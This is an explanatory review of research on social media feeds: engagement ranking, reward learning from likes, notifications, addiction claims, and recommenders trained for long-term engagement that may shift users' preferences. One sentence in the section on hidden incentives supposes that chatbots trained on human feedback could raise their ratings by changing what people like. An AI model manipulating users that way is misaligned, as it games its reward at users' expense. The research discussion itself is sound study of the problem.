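In the seven-week X experiment described earlier, Gauthier and colleagues also collected the first 100 posts from some participants' algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Political activists accounted for 27% of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 22% in the chronological feed, while the share from news organisations was 11%, compared with 27%. Entertainment accounts gained the most, with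 52% compared with 42%, so a good deal of what engagement ranking favours is presumably just entertaining.

For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues used 1,120 new X accounts run by a language model instead of human participants. Each account had one of 14 personas with a fixed political outlook and spent 24 days after the 2024 US election reading both feeds, liking posts and following people. Toxic posts made up about 5.4% of the algorithmic feed and 3.9% of the other feed, a 39% difference. Posts that set social groups against each other in moral terms were 32% more common in the algorithmic feed, at about 18.5% compared with 14%.

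These averages combine very different results for left- and right-leaning accounts. The algorithmic feed showed left-leaning accounts 80% more toxic posts than the chronological feed did, but there was no detectable difference for right-leaning accounts. It also showed both groups more right-leaning posts, but did not show either group more left-leaning posts. If the algorithm were mainly exploiting loyalty to one's own side, it should have shown left-leaning accounts more left-leaning posts too.

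The evidence on prestige is also mixed. Posts with many likes did well in Gauthier and colleagues' data, but Morosini and colleagues found no clear overall advantage for authors with many followers. The audits support the PRIME account best on anger and moralised conflict.

Findings about political amplification also depend on what researchers measure. Huszár and colleagues estimated that Twitter amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries, but found no significant link between an individual politician's party and how much that politician was amplified, as *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) points out.

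Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked more directly at what users want. They identified the basic human values expressed by posts in 715 US users' feeds and compared them with the values those users said they held. They attribute the misalignment they found to tensions in engagement itself. If they are right, predicting engagement more accurately would not remove the misalignment.

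### How time spent can rise while the user is worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can happen even on a platform that only wants its users to be happy. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl when guests empty it. This is fine if the bowl held salad, but guests may keep eating potato chips they wish the host would stop bringing. The bowl ends up empty in both cases, so the host can't tell from that alone whether a refill would make the guests happier.

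In their model, a user has a reflective side, whose preferences count as the real ones, and an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. Suppose each post is worth 1.5 units while the reflective side is interested and nothing afterwards, and the user could otherwise spend the time on something worth 1 unit. Each post then brings a net gain of 0.5 while the interest lasts. If there is a 90% chance after each post that the interest continues, it lasts 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 posts on average, for an average total gain of 5.

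The user would now like to leave. But each post has some probability *p* of hooking the impulsive side, which moves straight on to the next one. This adds *p* / (1 − *p*) posts on average, each of which costs the user 1 unit of better-spent time:

session length = 10 + *p* / (1 − *p*)

net benefit = 5 − *p* / (1 − *p*)

| Chance that a post hooks the user | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
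| 0% | 10 posts | 5 |
| 50% | 11 posts | 4 |
| 75% | 13 posts | 2 |
| 80% | 14 posts | 1 |
| 90% | 0 posts (the user stays away) | 0 |

As the posts become more moreish, sessions get longer and the user gets less out of them. Sessions are longest at 15 posts, where the benefit reaches zero. At 90%, a visit would leave the user worse off, so they quit. A platform that tracked only session length would see it rise steadily, then suddenly lose the user.

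Better posts can lengthen sessions too. If nothing hooked the user but the feed stayed interesting for an average of 14 posts, the session would again last 14 posts, but the benefit would be 7 instead of 1. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which has happened. A livelier post may both make users want more and benefit them more. If so, time and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge.

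Users in the model are worse off than they would be with a less moreish feed. On average, though, nobody is worse off than they would be without the app, because users know roughly what a visit is worth and stay away if it isn't worthwhile. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past use changes how much a person will enjoy using, or not using, something later. The model shows that the problem is possible, but not how common it is.

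### From amplification to exploitation

To show that an algorithm exploits users, a critic needs evidence that they would object on reflection to what it amplifies, since it may just be serving their tastes. The Twitter audit provides some evidence of this for political tweets. Northwestern University's *social media algorithms exploit how humans learn from their peers* (2023) cites surveys in which Twitter and Facebook users were unhappy with the amount of extreme political content in their feeds.

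But users do want some of what ranking gives them. They slightly preferred Twitter's ranked tweets overall, and a feed based on their own choices would have left hostility towards their opponents about the same. Studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers of extreme YouTube videos often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites. This suggests that many of them were looking for such videos, although researchers had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led people to them step by step.

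Comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one also has problems. Sorting by time favours accounts that post constantly, which may be why news organisations supplied more than a quarter of the chronological posts in the X experiment. The result could be read as the algorithm demoting news or as sorting by time over-representing it. X's algorithmic feed also includes accounts the user doesn't follow, unlike the chronological one, so an audit of the two measures the effect of switching feeds rather than the effect of ranking alone.

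Past ranking also shapes the chronological feed, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. Gauthier and colleagues found that users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. If these users had switched back, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never switched. In the audit with AI agents, the accounts had picked whom to follow from X's list of suggestions, so X had influenced the baseline before the study began.

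This may explain why switching the algorithm on moved users' views on policy and current events about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. An earlier large experiment with Meta also found no effect on political attitudes from giving Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. If users keep following the accounts that the algorithm introduced, switching it off removes only part of its influence, and experiments that do so will understate its effect. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways the study could not measure. Neither switch significantly changed users' wellbeing or their hostility towards the other party.

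## How likes, notifications and fear of exclusion shape use

People who post on social media get likes, comments and shares, and their phones alert them when these arrive. Baumeister and Leary thought that approval matters because it can lead to acceptance. If so, these signals should affect how people use an app regardless of how it ranks their posts.

### How likes affect when people post

A laboratory rat that gets more food for pressing a lever presses it more often. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether likes have a similar effect on posting. In their model, the effort of posting is a reason to wait, but waiting also means going without likes, which is a greater loss when likes have been plentiful.

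After each post, the model calculates how much better or worse it did than expected:

δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ

*R* is the number of likes the post received and τ is the wait before it. *C* is the effort that posting costs this user, so *C*/τ is large when posts come in quick succession. *R̄* is the user's running estimate of their average net reward per day, so *R̄*τ is what they could have expected to earn in that time. The result changes both the estimate and the user's "policy", which sets how long they tend to wait:

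new *R̄* = *R̄* + αδ

new policy = policy + α × (τ − previous τ) × δ

The learning rate, α, is how strongly the user responds to each result. Suppose *C* is 20, *R̄* is 5 and α is 0.01. The user waited three days before the previous post, but now posts after two and gets 30 likes. Then δ = 30 − 10 − 10 = 10, so *R̄* rises to 5.1 and the policy falls by 0.1. Posting sooner went better than expected, so the user will tend to post sooner again. With only 12 likes, δ would have been −8 and the policy would have risen by 0.08.

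For a given number of likes, δ is highest when τ = √(*C*/*R̄*). With *C* at 20, the best wait is two days if *R̄* is 5 and one day if *R̄* is 20.

Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to about 852,000 posts by 2,039 Instagram users. For about 70% of the users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model in which likes made no difference. The average wait between posts was about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter when a user's estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On three forums about gardening and fashion, the difference was between 8% and 18%.

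These data can't rule out other explanations. For example, someone on holiday may have more to post and also post pictures that people like more. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes freely for 25 minutes. Posts received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and roughly three times as many, 10 to 19, in the other, supposedly from other participants. Likes did affect behaviour, but the effect was small: the average wait between posts was only about 11% longer when likes were scarce.

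Habit also affects how often people post. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared several models using data from 2,696 Twitter users. The best ones combined learning from likes with habit, a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of likes, and they outperformed Lindström and colleagues' model. People who posted more often relied more on habit, so hiding like counts might do least to change the behaviour of the heaviest posters. Women and younger people relied somewhat more on likes. Turner and colleagues found no relationship between any of these patterns and users' wellbeing.

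The evidence suggests that teenagers are only slightly more sensitive to likes than adults, despite the usual worries about them. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) fitted the earlier model to data from 16,613 Instagram users and found that the average learning rate was 44% higher in teenagers than in adults in their thirties. But individuals varied so much that the difference was only 0.08 standard deviations. If learning rates followed a bell curve, the average teenager would be more sensitive to likes than about 53% of those adults.

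The same researchers ran a meme-posting experiment with 194 people. When likes became scarce, mood ratings fell by about 6 points among participants aged 16 to 20 and by less than 3 among those in their thirties. The two groups did not differ in how the change affected their posting speed. A measure of engagement could therefore miss the main way likes affected the younger participants.

### Learning to express outrage

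Likes may also change what people post. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, trained software to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong together with blame or a wish to punish. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of them had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane.

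When a user's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. For someone who would otherwise have posted 40 outraged tweets, that is about one more. The analysis controlled for how much each person tweeted, how many followers they had and how much approval their other tweets received. Brady and colleagues argue that such small effects can add up, especially for politicians and others with large audiences. They also found that the effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, so it probably doesn't keep compounding at the same rate.

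People also learn by watching others. Users in more politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after researchers controlled for the users' own politics, and they responded less to likes. These users may already have learned from their feeds that outrage was normal. Angry people may also choose to follow extreme accounts, which would explain part of the pattern.

Two experiments with 120 people each tested cause and effect more directly. Participants scrolled through a simulated feed, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. When outraged tweets earned more likes, participants chose them more often as the task went on. In the second experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to post those. Because the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect likes, the experiments show that people can learn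 what a network rewards, but not how much they care about likes without that incentive.

This matters for ranking because a post can only get likes from people who see it. In an audit by Milli and colleagues, Twitter's engagement-based timeline contained angrier tweets than the chronological one. If the ranking gives angry posts a larger audience, the people who write them will tend to get more likes and may post more of the same. Brady and colleagues suggest this, but their study tested only how likes affect the person posting. They also measured what people wrote, and people can express outrage without feeling much of it.

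### Notifications, streaks and visible counts

Notifications give people a reason to open an app when they had not planned to. But in a one-week randomised trial with 205 people, turning notifications off changed neither how often people checked their phones nor how long they spent on them. It made checking feel less habitual, but it also increased fear of missing out. One explanation is that, without notifications, people have to check their phones to find out whether a friend has written.

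In an earlier, much smaller test with similarly mixed results, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the telecoms firm Telefónica asked 30 people to turn off notifications for 24 hours. Participants felt less distracted and more productive but worried about missing messages, Quartz reports. Two years later, 13 still had different notification settings. Facebook's year-long test, described earlier, found that extra notifications eventually reduced engagement.

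On Snapchat, a messaging app, a streak counts the consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other pictures or videos. It ends if either of them stops, so someone who misses a day loses the count for their friend as well. Keeping it going may take only a few seconds, but the risk of losing it for both people could turn a friendly habit into an obligation. It could also lead both to open the app every day, whether or not they have anything to say. These effects are inferred from the design, and none of the experiments described here tested streaks separately.

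Visible counts show people how much approval others receive. Someone pleased with twenty likes may be less pleased when a friend gets two hundred. Lindström and colleagues found preliminary evidence on the three forums that people judged their likes partly by comparison with other people's, but they caution that these data cannot establish the cause. Counts also show newcomers what a group approves of. In the first outrage experiment, participants who had just seen a feed full of popular outraged tweets had odds of about five to one of choosing an outraged tweet on their first turn. They could have learned what the group approved of from the number of such tweets as well as from the likes, because both differed from those in the other participants' feed. Da Silva Pinho and colleagues note that Instagram has allowed users to hide likes on their accounts since 2021.

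### Slot machines and dopamine

Popular accounts often compare social media to a slot machine. The idea is that people keep checking because they can't predict when the next reward will come, much as gamblers keep playing because any spin might win. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) open *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* with this comparison, then describe randomly assigning 237 people to receive notifications as usual, in batches at predictable times, or not at all. Batching can improve wellbeing, as the title states, but the benefit could come from more predictable notifications or from fewer interruptions.

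Evidence that people learn from likes doesn't confirm the slot machine theory, which predicts that an unpredictable supply of likes will keep people coming back more than a steady supply with the same average. Lindström and colleagues varied how many likes people received, but they didn't test the effect of unpredictability. Their model depends on the average, so it predicts that someone who reliably gets 30 likes per post will post more often than someone who reliably gets 3. Their experiment also concerned posting, whereas the comparison with gambling is usually about scrolling and checking.

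Claims about dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, go further beyond the evidence. The model comes from a theory that the background level of dopamine tracks the average rate of reward, and in a laboratory study, people responded faster after taking a drug that raised dopamine. But Lindström and colleagues state that their behavioural data cannot show what happens in the brain. Imaging studies have found that the brain processes likes in much the same way as non-social rewards. This makes it plausible that likes are rewarding, but it isn't a sign of addiction, because the brain also responds to a good meal as a reward.

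Da Silva Pinho and colleagues also examined brain scans of 96 people aged 18 to 24. The size of the amygdala, a region involved in processing emotion and feedback, was related to sensitivity to likes, social anxiety and problematic use. The analysis was exploratory and cannot show whether social media had changed anyone's brain.

### Staying because everyone else is there

People may also use an app because not being on it would be worse. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this in experiments with US college students whose answers carried real incentives. On average, students wanted payment to give up TikTok or Instagram while everyone else kept using it, but would have paid for everyone, themselves included, to leave.

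These answers are consistent if a platform makes life worse for people who don't use it. Suppose, for illustration, that a student values no one using the platform at $0, everyone using it at −$10, and being the only one off it at −$60. The student would demand at least $50 to leave alone, but would pay up to $10 for everyone to leave. The usual way to value a free product is to ask how much someone would need to be paid to give it up, which would count the $50 as a benefit. But most of that $50 reflects the harm of being left out, which exists only because other students use the platform.

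Bursztyn and colleagues found that both platforms benefited the students by the usual measure, but the benefit became a loss when the researchers counted the effects on non-users. They also found that large shares of active users would prefer that the platforms did not exist.

This points to fear of exclusion because other obvious reasons for staying fit less well. Someone who simply enjoyed the videos would want payment to leave, but wouldn't pay to have the app taken away from everyone. If users wanted help to stop scrolling, they might welcome the app's disappearance, but would have less reason to demand payment for quitting on their own. Bursztyn and colleagues give social exclusion as an example of what non-users can suffer, and compare it with the low status that can come from not owning luxury brands.

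Fear may not be the whole explanation. A student who leaves Instagram may miss invitations, which is a practical loss even for someone who doesn't worry about it. Others may want a platform gone because they think it harms their friends or society. College students also have unusually dense social lives, so a middle-aged user with a few scattered contacts might feel much less pressure to stay.

Fear of being left out can trap users on a platform even without a ranking algorithm. A chronological feed could have the same effect if all of a user's friends used it. Users can't solve the problem by leaving one at a time. Engagement data would not reveal it, because a visit from someone afraid of being left out counts the same as any other.

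### How much use people would rather avoid

Even someone with no fear of missing out may use an app more than they want to. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran a randomised experiment to separate two reasons for this. One is habit formation, in which using an app today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow. The other is poor self-control, in which people use it more than they had planned.

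To test for habits, the researchers paid some people to cut their use for a limited period. These participants continued to use social media less after the payments ended, as one would expect if their earlier use had been feeding a habit. To test self-control, the researchers let people limit their own future screen time. People who expected to follow their plans would not need such limits, but offering them reduced use substantially. People also seemed to pay little attention to how habits form and to underestimate their self-control problems.

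From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. By that estimate, someone who averages 100 minutes a day would spend 31 fewer minutes on social media if they had perfect self-control. The 31% is a share of usage, not the share of users who are addicted. The researchers did not observe it directly, but calculated it using an economic model that compares actual users with hypothetical ones who always do what they planned.

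Participants reported that cutting back made them less likely to lose sleep over their phones or use them to procrastinate, according to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. This supports the idea that they didn't value some of the use they gave up. However, people who know they are in a study about reducing screen time may be inclined to report that it helped.

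### Whether to call it addiction

In a policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) call their result evidence that "digital addiction" drives about a third of social media use. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood use "addiction" much more narrowly. They surveyed 380 US Instagram users, with an average age of 44, and 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted. Only 2%, or about eight people, had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction, according to Nature Asia's press release *Psychology* (2025).

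Anderson and Wood think most excessive use is habit, and that the news media encourage people to call it addiction. They found that over three years, 4,383 US news articles mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 mentioned "social media habit". In an experiment with another 824 users, they asked some to think of their use as an addiction. Those users felt less in control of their use and blamed both themselves and Instagram more.

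Their measure was the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, a questionnaire based on signs of addiction such as craving, withdrawal and failed attempts to cut down. Such questionnaires have their own problems. In *Hooked on virtual social life*, 5% of respondents scored high enough to indicate problematic use, but 18% were highly preoccupied with social media. The paper points out that the preoccupation question measures time spent thinking about social media, and that people also spend a lot of time thinking about what they said to friends or plan to do with them. A person can therefore score highly on that question just by having a social life that is partly online.

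Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals recognises social media addiction, so there is no official cut-off for it. Esther Rincón, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), still reports very serious cases among children and adolescents, including school failure and family conflict. She adds that patients rarely come in saying they are addicted to Instagram, and that problems with digital media usually accompany another condition such as anxiety. Another psychologist, Natalia Martín-María, notes that Anderson and Wood's survey included only adults and says it should be repeated with people aged 12 to 30.

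The 31% and the 2% are compatible because they measure different things. Millions of people could each spend half an hour a day more than they intended without craving the app or suffering when they can't use it. Together they would waste a large amount of time, but very few would be clinical cases.

Whether people call overuse a habit or an addiction could affect what they do about it. If most overuse is habit, changing what triggers it, for example by keeping the phone out of sight, may work better than relying on willpower. Techdirt's *The 'Social Media Addiction' Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026) suggests that talk of addiction may do more harm than the apps. A two-minute exercise that made adults feel less in control is weak support for such a broad claim. Even if overuse is a habit, companies may still be responsible for it, because they can design apps to form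 habits. Their responsibility became an issue at a trial in Los Angeles in January 2026.

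## When changing a user's preferences raises engagement

Most of the ranking systems described so far predict how a user will react to the next post. Some platforms also train their systems on what happens over the following days or weeks, such as how soon the user comes back. This can reward a system for changing the user's tastes, because someone with different tastes may click more from then on.

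### Training on the next reaction or on weeks of use

Suppose a feed can show a user either calm or provocative posts. Calm posts produce 0.5 units of engagement per session. Provocative posts produce 0.3 per session for the first three sessions, then 0.8 from the fourth session on, because the user's tastes have changed by then.

| Sessions so far | Total from calm posts | Total from provocative posts |
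|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

A system trained only on the next reaction picks calm posts every time, because they earn 0.5 and provocative posts earn 0.3. A system trained on the ten-session total does better with provocative posts, which earn 6.5 compared with 5.0 for calm posts. All of that advantage comes from changing the user's tastes. If they had stayed the same, ten sessions of provocative posts would have earned only 3.0.

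The usual method for long-term training is reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns which ones lead to the highest total reward. Later rewards normally count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the reward for each session of delay:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If γ is 0, only the next reaction counts. If the user in the example keeps coming back indefinitely, provocative posts score higher whenever γ is above about 0.74.

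The example assumes that provocative posts change the user's tastes without driving the user away. If they did drive users away, long-term training would favour calm posts. *Supervised Learning-enhanced Multi-Group Actor Critic for Live Stream Allocation in Feed* (2024) describes a five-day test on Kwai, an app from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. Inserting a live stream at every opportunity greatly increased live-stream viewing but hurt retention and total time in the app. Optimising over a longer period can therefore protect users from a feed that grabs attention in ways they soon tire of.

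A system trained only on the user's next reaction can also cause harm. If the user acquires a taste for provocation elsewhere, the system will supply provocative content because it scores 0.8, against 0.5 for the alternative.

### Simulating how a feed would change its users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way for companies to check, before launching a new recommender, whether it would shift users' preferences. They represent a user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, then multiply the two lists, as X does when it gathers posts, to get the item's value to that user.

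Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method assumes that people tend to choose what they value most, with some randomness. A neural network learns from records of what users saw and chose. It estimates a user's current preferences from their history, uses this assumption to predict their next choice, and adjusts when the prediction is wrong.

The trained model can then stand in for the user. The new recommender offers some items, the model simulates the user's choice, and that choice is added to the user's history before the next round. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of how preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

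To judge those changes, Carroll and colleagues compare them with "safe shifts", meaning preferences they are willing to treat as unproblematic. They use two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would develop if the feed chose items at random. The distance from a baseline is:

D = sum over time of the average of (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ)

Here *x*ₜ is the item the user chooses at step *t*, *u*ₜ represents the user's preferences under the recommender, and *u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ represents their preferences under the baseline. The distance D is large if the user chooses things they would otherwise have cared little about. In the ten-session example, with initial tastes as the baseline, provocative posts add nothing to the distance for three sessions and then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for each of the other seven, so D = 3.5.

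The penalty works by adding to the recommender's score the value that the chosen items would have had under each baseline. If a random feed would not have changed the user's tastes, and all three terms count equally, provocative posts score 6.5 + 3.0 + 3.0 = 12.5. Calm posts score 5.0 + 5.0 + 5.0 = 15.0, so the recommender would choose the calm posts.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because they had to know the users' true preferences to check its estimates. These users drifted towards tastes that suited what they expected the feed to offer. Some tastes also made users more predictable, which let a recommender get more engagement from them.

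| Training | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next reaction | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term engagement with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Training the system for long-term engagement produced 31% more engagement than training it on the next reaction, but judged by users' initial preferences, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. It pushed most users towards the same narrow range of tastes, as did training on the next reaction, though less strongly. Training only on the next reaction removes the direct reward for changing users' preferences, but users still adapt to what they see, and the feed still favours whatever gets a reaction now.

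The penalty cut engagement by about 30% compared with unpenalised long-term training. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but few companies would agree. Their method also understated the problem when it had to estimate preferences. It gave an unpenalised recommender trained on the learned user model a total score of 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. The estimates still ranked this recommender below the penalised version, so a company could use them to choose between the two, but not to judge how bad the unpenalised one was.

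The researchers deliberately built a setting in which changing users' preferences would raise engagement. Other simulations also depend heavily on their assumptions about people. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) describes a simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple recommender learned to tamper with users' preferences. It could do this because the simulated users became more polarised when they saw opposing views. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) criticises earlier models for assuming that users passively absorb whatever they are shown. Real users may cut back on recommended content and gradually return to their earlier opinions.

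### How a short-sighted system can learn to look ahead

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that training a model only on immediate reactions can fail to prevent it from changing users' preferences. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. For example, a system graded on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. In the paper, an incentive is "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it did not exist.

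They tested this with a simple game. In each round, a selfish move earns 0.5 more than a cooperative one but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that counts only the current round's reward should be selfish, and ordinary short-sighted learners were. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often learned to cooperate, giving up reward now for more later. No learner was designed to look ahead, but those that happened to cooperate did better over time and so were copied.

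In a feed, the equivalent of cooperation could be showing posts that do badly today but make users easier to engage next month. Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and people who liked what they saw used the service more. Copying the best learners improved accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in learners that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, so a system may be safer simply because it predicts poorly.

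One possible fix is to keep moving learners between separate groups of users, so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. This greatly reduced the problem in the game but did not work in the news recommender.

A/B testing resembles this copying. Short tests should weaken the effect, because changes in users' tastes have little time to raise engagement. But copying sometimes revealed the hidden incentive even when the researchers compared learners after every round, because a learner that cooperated in one round had probably cooperated in the round before. These toy systems can't show how often ordinary product testing selects algorithms that change users' preferences. The problem could also affect chatbots trained on human feedback, since one way to get better ratings is to change what people like.

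### Platforms that train for return visits

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou trained a recommender to shorten the time between a user leaving the app and opening it again. For each request, software sets eight of the ranking weights, including those for watch time, likes, follows and comments, and then shows the six videos with the highest scores.

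The system's reward also includes watch time and interactions, partly because return visits happen too late and depend on too many outside events to provide much training signal on their own. Its discount factor is 0.95 per session, which is high enough for provocative posts to yield the most reward in the ten-session example if the user keeps coming back.

Kuaishou randomly divided users between this system and its existing method of tuning the weights. The new system's advantage grew slowly for 80 days, then rose sharply before levelling off after about day 100. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a later system trained on the long-term value of ties between individual users and the creators they watch. The company tested it on 20% of users of its short-video feed.

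| Measure | Trained on return time | Trained on user–creator ties |
|---|---|---|
| App opens | +0.450% | – |
| Daily active users | +0.2% | – |
| Next-day retention | +0.053% | – |
| Seventh-day retention | +0.063% | – |
| Weekly retention | – | +0.021% |
| Average watch time | – | +0.131% |
| Daily time in app | – | +0.083% |

These gains are small because Kuaishou had already optimised the systems. Cai and colleagues consider a 0.1% rise in daily active users significant, which shows how serious a 30% loss of engagement would be. Training on user–creator ties had a far larger effect on a live-streaming feed where the goal was revenue, which rose by 38.64%. Ties to creators can evidently be worth a lot of money, though the figure doesn't show whether viewers became more attached to creators or just found ones they preferred.

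Other companies have published less specific results or fewer details about their tests of similar methods. *AURO* (2023) describes a live test of training for retention on a short-video platform with about 25 million active users. The main measure was how often people returned over seven days. Carroll and colleagues credit YouTube and Meta with notable work on reinforcement learning for recommendations, and say such work has significantly improved real-world performance.

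The incentive to change users therefore exists in products with very large audiences. But these companies measured visits and viewing, which also rise when a feed gets better at finding what people already like.

### Looking for preference shifts in real users

To show that a platform profits from changing preferences, researchers would need evidence that its feed changed what people want, that this change raised engagement, and that training favoured the feed because of that increase. The field evidence is mostly about whether feeds change people at all.

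Even a lasting change in behaviour may not be a change in taste. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign to get people to sleep. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform boosted short videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

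Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender detecting an existing taste. It had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether they liked them. The campaign provided that data, and the feed then showed those users more celebrity videos. A week of watching them might also have created some of the taste, which viewing data can't easily rule out. It is doubtful that the better match benefited these users, since the platform was trying to get them to go to bed.

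Recommendations can change tastes in ways people may welcome. For *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro and Gómez (2022) gave 110 people in southern Europe daily recommendations of varied electronic music for 12 weeks. Most had not known or liked the genre much, and they became more open to it. However, the study did not involve a system trained to maximise engagement.

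The X experiment provides stronger evidence that a commercial feed can change what people choose. Among users who began with a chronological feed, 11.7% of those assigned to the algorithmic feed later followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who kept the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues also found that switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. The shift in opinion seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, so the feed may have strengthened existing leanings. The experiment can't show whether users engaged more because their views had changed, or whether the algorithm's training had favoured changing them.

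Tests on YouTube have mostly failed to find large changes in political attitudes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants used a YouTube-like site with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, a "slanted" version of the site offered three videos from the same side and one from the other, while a balanced version offered two from each side. Participants watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes in total.

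The slanted version changed what people watched but barely changed their attitudes. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. In one experiment, conservatives became more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05, but nearly all the other effects on attitudes were too small to distinguish from zero. The design could detect persuasion, because the choice of first video did affect moderates' opinions. A fourth experiment, which assigned some people increasingly extreme videos, also produced little change.

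Liu and colleagues caution that they could not test months of exposure or effects on a small number of susceptible people. They also cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges led participants to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) used bots to separate the algorithm's effect from users' own choices. The bots first watched the same videos as a real person. Some then continued with that person's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. The recommendations were more moderate than the choices, especially for people who watched a lot of highly partisan videos. This is good evidence that YouTube wasn't pushing such viewers to new extremes at the time. But the method takes viewers' tastes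 as given, so it would miss any influence that earlier recommendations had on those tastes.

Experiments that change the feed for a few users also leave the supply of posts largely unchanged. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Facebook and Instagram experiment that found no effect on polarisation. If ranking leads creators to make different posts, it could influence everyone's attitudes, including the control group's. More broadly, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that field studies observe real people but usually for short periods, while simulations can run for any length of time but rely on assumptions about how people behave.

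### Why no baseline is neutral

To measure a preference shift, researchers have to decide what the user would otherwise have wanted. If they use the user's initial preferences, they treat every change as suspect. By that standard, the people who came to enjoy electronic music shifted in an unsafe direction, and the best feed would keep everyone as they were. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want that, so they also use random recommendations as a baseline.

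Ideally, they would ask how someone's preferences would develop if that person knew about everything on offer and had full control over what to see. A random feed is a practical substitute, but it still depends on what is available. If half the posts on a platform are celebrity gossip, half of a random feed will be gossip too, perhaps because creators learned that gossip ranked well. Ashton and Franklin object that comparison with a random feed doesn't show whether a change in preferences is welcome.

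They also discuss a proposal to use the preferences someone would have had if they had never used the system. Those preferences are hard to estimate, and friends, advertisers and television would still have shaped them. The X experiment showed that a chronological feed can contain accounts that the algorithm led people to follow.

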